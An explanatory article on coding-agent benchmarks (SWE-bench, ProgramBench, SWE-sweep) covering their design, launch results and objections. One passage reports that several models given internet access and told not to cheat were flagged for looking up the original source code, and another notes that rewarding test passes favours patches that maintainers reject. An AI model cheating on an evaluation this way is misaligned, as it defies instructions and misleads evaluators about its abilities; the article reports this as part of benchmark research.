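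The result depends on the assumption that the models' mistakes are independent, which shash42 admits is unrealistic. Models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. Suppose either model has a 95% chance of solving each of 500 easy candidates and a 45% chance of solving each of 500 hard ones. The first model still solves about 700 of the 1,000, but 275 of the 300 it fails are hard. The second model would then score about 49% on those 300. If every task were either certain or impossible for both models, the second model would score zero. Real cases lie in between, and even a modest effect would make scores rise faster than ability.

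Neither the original selection of SWE-bench tasks nor the later screening for Verified depended on whether a model could solve them. Such filtering would have made little difference in 2023 anyway, because the false gain cannot be larger than the share of candidate tasks that the first model solves, and the best model then solved about 2%.

The lack of a filter also matters for Press's reply on contamination. If the team had discarded every task that a model solved, they would have discarded the memorised ones too, and a launch score near zero would have been no evidence about whether models had memorised tasks.

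shash42 asks a broader question that is more troublesome for SWE-bench: what is the simplest way to raise the score, and what would a model trained that way still be unable to do? According to shash42, Press's guide was ahead of its time in raising this kind of problem, but people tend to overlook that part. On SWE-bench, a developer can raise the score by training a model on many past bug fixes and rewarding it whenever the tests pass. The model gets the same reward for a tidy patch as for one that a maintainer would send back, which may partly explain why so many patches in METR's study passed the tests but failed review.

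## What Press says about automating software work

In talks in 2025, Press asked whether language models can complete tasks from end to end. SWE-bench tests this for one kind of task, fixing a bug that somebody has already described. To automate software work, agents would also have to build whole programs and maintain existing software without waiting for bug reports. An agent may do well at one of these and badly at the others. Press has since helped create ProgramBench, which tests whether agents can build programs, and SWE-sweep, which tests whether they can find unreported bugs.

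He also claimed in the talks that academics on small budgets can steer the field by building tests. SWE-bench is good evidence for that, since a university group made it and the largest AI companies then competed on it. ProgramBench may have a similar influence. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, names it as one of three strong contenders to replace the SWE-bench family. But ProgramBench is a weaker example of academic influence, because 11 of its 12 authors had posts at Meta. A university group could still have afforded the model charges, since running nine models on all 200 tasks came to about $9,000 at the average costs the team published, not counting salaries or computers.

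### Rebuilding a program from the outside

In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds an existing program by writing source code and a build script that turns the code into a working program. The agent has the original's documentation and can run the original on any input to see the output. For example, to rebuild jq, a tool that extracts data from structured text files, the agent could run jq on a small file, note the output, and write code that produces the same output.

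The file's permissions let the agent run the original program but not read it. The agent has no internet access. It may use any programming language and has up to 1,000 steps and six hours.

The tasks range from small command-line tools to the video software FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code in 50 files, whereas the median fix in SWE-bench changes about 15 lines.

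To produce the hidden tests, Yang and colleagues had a coding agent study each program and its source code. The agent wrote tests, checked which lines of the program they ran, and added more tests to reach the rest. Each test gives the program an input and checks what it prints, what files it creates, or whether it reports an error. The researchers threw out any test that the original program did not pass every time, and any that a dummy program could pass. That left a median of 770 tests per task.

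These tests check only behaviour, so they cannot fail a solution for using a different function name, as some SWE-bench tests do. But they miss some behaviour, and those for the PHP interpreter run about 62% of its lines, only slightly less than the 65% run by the project's own tests.

A task counts as *resolved* only if the rebuilt program passes every test. It counts as *almost resolved* if the program passes at least 95% of them. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, no model had resolved a single task:

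| Model | Resolved | Almost resolved | Model calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Four smaller models also scored 0% on both measures. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best result, almost resolving six of the 200 tasks (3.0%). Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the launch results are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

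Low effort may explain some of the failures. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 calls per task, very few for a program of several thousand lines and far below the 1,000-step limit. A scaffold that pushed it to continue might have raised its score. But more effort did not guarantee a better result, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 made five times as many calls as Opus 4.7 and had fewer almost-resolved tasks.

The researchers also tested whether models relied on source code they remembered from training by making them write in a different language from the original. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored noticeably lower, all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The two Claude models could have scored lower because they could no longer rely on remembered code, or because the new language suited the task less well.

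The researchers gave four models unrestricted internet access and told them not to cheat. A panel of nine AI judges flagged Claude Sonnet 4.6 for cheating on 36% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21% and Gemini 3 Flash on 20%, mostly for looking up the original source code. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the exact rates are uncertain. The researchers decided that blocking the internet was safer than trying to detect cheating.

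Even a perfect score on ProgramBench would leave part of the job untested. The models tended to put their code in a single file, with longer functions than human programmers use. The tests do not penalise this, but whoever had to change the program later might object, much as the maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that worked. The agent also doesn't have to decide what the program should do, as someone inventing a new product would, because it can run the original program to see what should happen in any situation.

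Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* makes a similar point about MirrorCode, another test in which agents write large software packages from scratch. It calls the setting "highly structured".

### Objections to ProgramBench

Soon after the launch, a forum post titled *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argued that no agent could fairly resolve some of the tasks. Its example is seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences. According to the post, the hidden tests use two seqtk commands, including `kfreq`, that the documentation given to the agent does not mention. An agent being tested would have no reason to try them. The agent that wrote the tests could find them because it had read the source code.

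Yang and colleagues had already acknowledged in the ProgramBench paper that undocumented functions could be close to impossible to discover, but they reported that an audit of all 200 tasks found no test using an undocumented option or command. The seqtk example contradicts that audit, and Press and his co-authors do not appear to have responded to the example publicly. Their general defence is that the agent can run the original program to discover any behaviour the tests expect, but that only helps if the agent knows which command to run.

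If the post is right about seqtk, the audit missed at least one case and may have missed others. Missed cases would affect the resolved rate most, because a single undocumented command can make a task impossible to resolve. They would affect the almost-resolved rate less, since a program can fail up to 5% of the tests and still count. Undocumented commands therefore probably don't explain most of the failures at launch, when even the best model passed fewer than 95% of the tests on 194 of the 200 tasks.

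One commenter on the post objected to the all-or-nothing marking. If a task has 770 tests and the rebuilt program has a 99% chance of passing each one independently, its chance of passing them all is 0.99 to the power of 770, or about 1 in 2,300. At 99.9% per test, that chance rises to 46%. Real tests are not independent, because one missing feature can fail dozens of them at once. Still, the resolved rate could stay near zero while models improve a great deal, and then climb quickly. A low score at launch is therefore weak evidence that agents are years away from building programs like these.

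Another commenter noticed that the test suites contained many tests marked as failed by the original program, including 79 in one task. The grading ignores these tests, so the problem is less serious than it sounds.

A third complaint was that nobody had measured how well people do. The median original program is almost eight years old and has 22 contributors. Few human programmers could reproduce one exactly in six hours, so the launch scores do not show that agents were worse than people at this task.

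### Finding bugs before anyone reports them

SWE-sweep, which came out in October 2026, uses past versions of 100 open-source projects that each contained many bugs, all fixed later. This gave about 41 bugs per project. The researchers kept only bugs that a careful reader could recognise from the code itself, for example because a function did not do what its comments described.

An agent receives the whole project and decides where to look and what to change. As in SWE-bench, a fix counts only if it passes the hidden test for that bug and all the project's existing tests still pass. According to Yang Liang, an agent that causes any of those existing tests to fail scores zero for the whole run, however many bugs it fixed.

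OpenAI's Astra 6 fixed about 390 bugs, a score of 9.5%. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also cites 9.5% as the best result in the SWE-sweep paper. A summary attached to Yang Liang's report gives 4.7% instead, but that is the score of the second-placed model, OpenAI's Sol 5.6. Most of the other models fixed less than 1%.

Astra 6 was also cheaper than the runner-up. It cost $32.50 per project, or a little over $8 per fixed bug, compared with about $37 per fixed bug for Sol 5.6. The more elaborate scaffolds Claude Code and Codex had no clear advantage over mini-SWE-agent. Letting agents work longer helped less and less, and later edits sometimes undid earlier repairs. The first ranking was incomplete, and the team still planned to add Anthropic's Fable.

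The 9.5% probably understates how many real bugs the agents found, because SWE-sweep counts only the bugs on its list. *PROBE* (2026), a similar benchmark with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 projects fixed, has the same limitation, because its list leaves out bugs that nobody had fixed by the end of the period studied. On PROBE, different agents tended to agree about what was wrong, and to disagree with the maintainers. An agent could therefore be useful to a project and still score badly on SWE-sweep. However, maintainers who fix one set of bugs may not want to spend time reviewing repairs to another.

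Patel and colleagues report a higher best score, 20.0%, on *Active-SWE* (2026), which has 1,663 tasks without bug reports. Another test, *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), covers bugs that appear during normal use of the software.

In all these tests, the agent is told to look for bugs. Patel and colleagues examined whether agents avoid creating new ones during ordinary work. They collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a bug that the first had introduced a median of 88 days earlier. In one pair, a contributor to pytest changed how pytest recognises a *virtual environment*, a separate folder of installed packages. The new code looked for a standard marker file. Environments made with conda, a popular package manager, had no such file, so pytest began collecting test files from installed packages. Users reported the problem 23 days later.

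The researchers gave agents only the original task, then ran the tests from both pull requests. On average, the 11 models completed the task in 60.7% of cases, but also avoided the later defect in only 14.8%. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 52 of the 212 cases (24.5%). When the researchers described the defect, the average success rate was 91.2%, so the models could usually handle the problem but did not address it unprompted. Asking Claude Opus 5 to anticipate problems raised its rate of doing both by about 11 points, though such prompts often made models worse at the original task.

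These figures are good evidence that agents repair problems far more reliably when somebody points them out, but much weaker evidence about how agents compare with human maintainers. They do not show that agents are less careful than people. Patel and colleagues included a pair only if the first pull request contained the defect, so the human contributors would score zero on the same measure. The bugs in SWE-sweep were also all in code that human maintainers were looking after.

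### AI progress, jobs and timelines

Digg reported two of Press's posts from October 2026 under its own headlines, "The challenge of building AI benchmarks from human tasks" and "Benchmarking the gap between AI agents' abilities and human needs". They show what concerned Press that month but not what he concluded, and neither contains a forecast.

SWE-bench shows why it is hard to build benchmarks from human tasks. It consists entirely of work that people had already done, and once agents can do most of that work, the test needs longer or harder tasks, which are scarcer and more difficult to grade. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the usual recipe, text-only tasks that experts can finish in several hours and a program can easily grade, is obsolete. It recommends giving up at least one of those features, or the assumption that human experts do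 better than the model. ProgramBench uses longer tasks that are still graded automatically.

Press co-authored two other benchmarks, which have no fixed list of correct answers. In CodeClash, which the SWE-bench team announced on its GitHub page as a test of "goals, not tasks", agents repeatedly improve programs that compete against each other. In AlgoTune, models try to make numerical programs run faster. Neither benchmark has a natural maximum score of 100%, because a rival can always improve and models can often make a program a little faster.

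Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task. The results from SWE-sweep suggest one reason. Agents are much better at fixing bugs than at noticing them, so somebody still has to find and describe most of the problems. A high score for repairing described bugs is therefore weak evidence of how much of a maintainer's job an agent could take over, and even weaker evidence of AI progress outside software, where checking an answer is often harder than running a set of tests.

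Press has said little in public about what this means for programmers. His clearest statement is still from late 2024, when he speculated that traditional programmers might become unnecessary within ten to fifteen years. He does not appear to have revised that view in light of ProgramBench or SWE-sweep, or to have said when he expects agents to run whole software projects. He also does not appear to have said publicly whether he thinks advanced AI poses serious risks to society.
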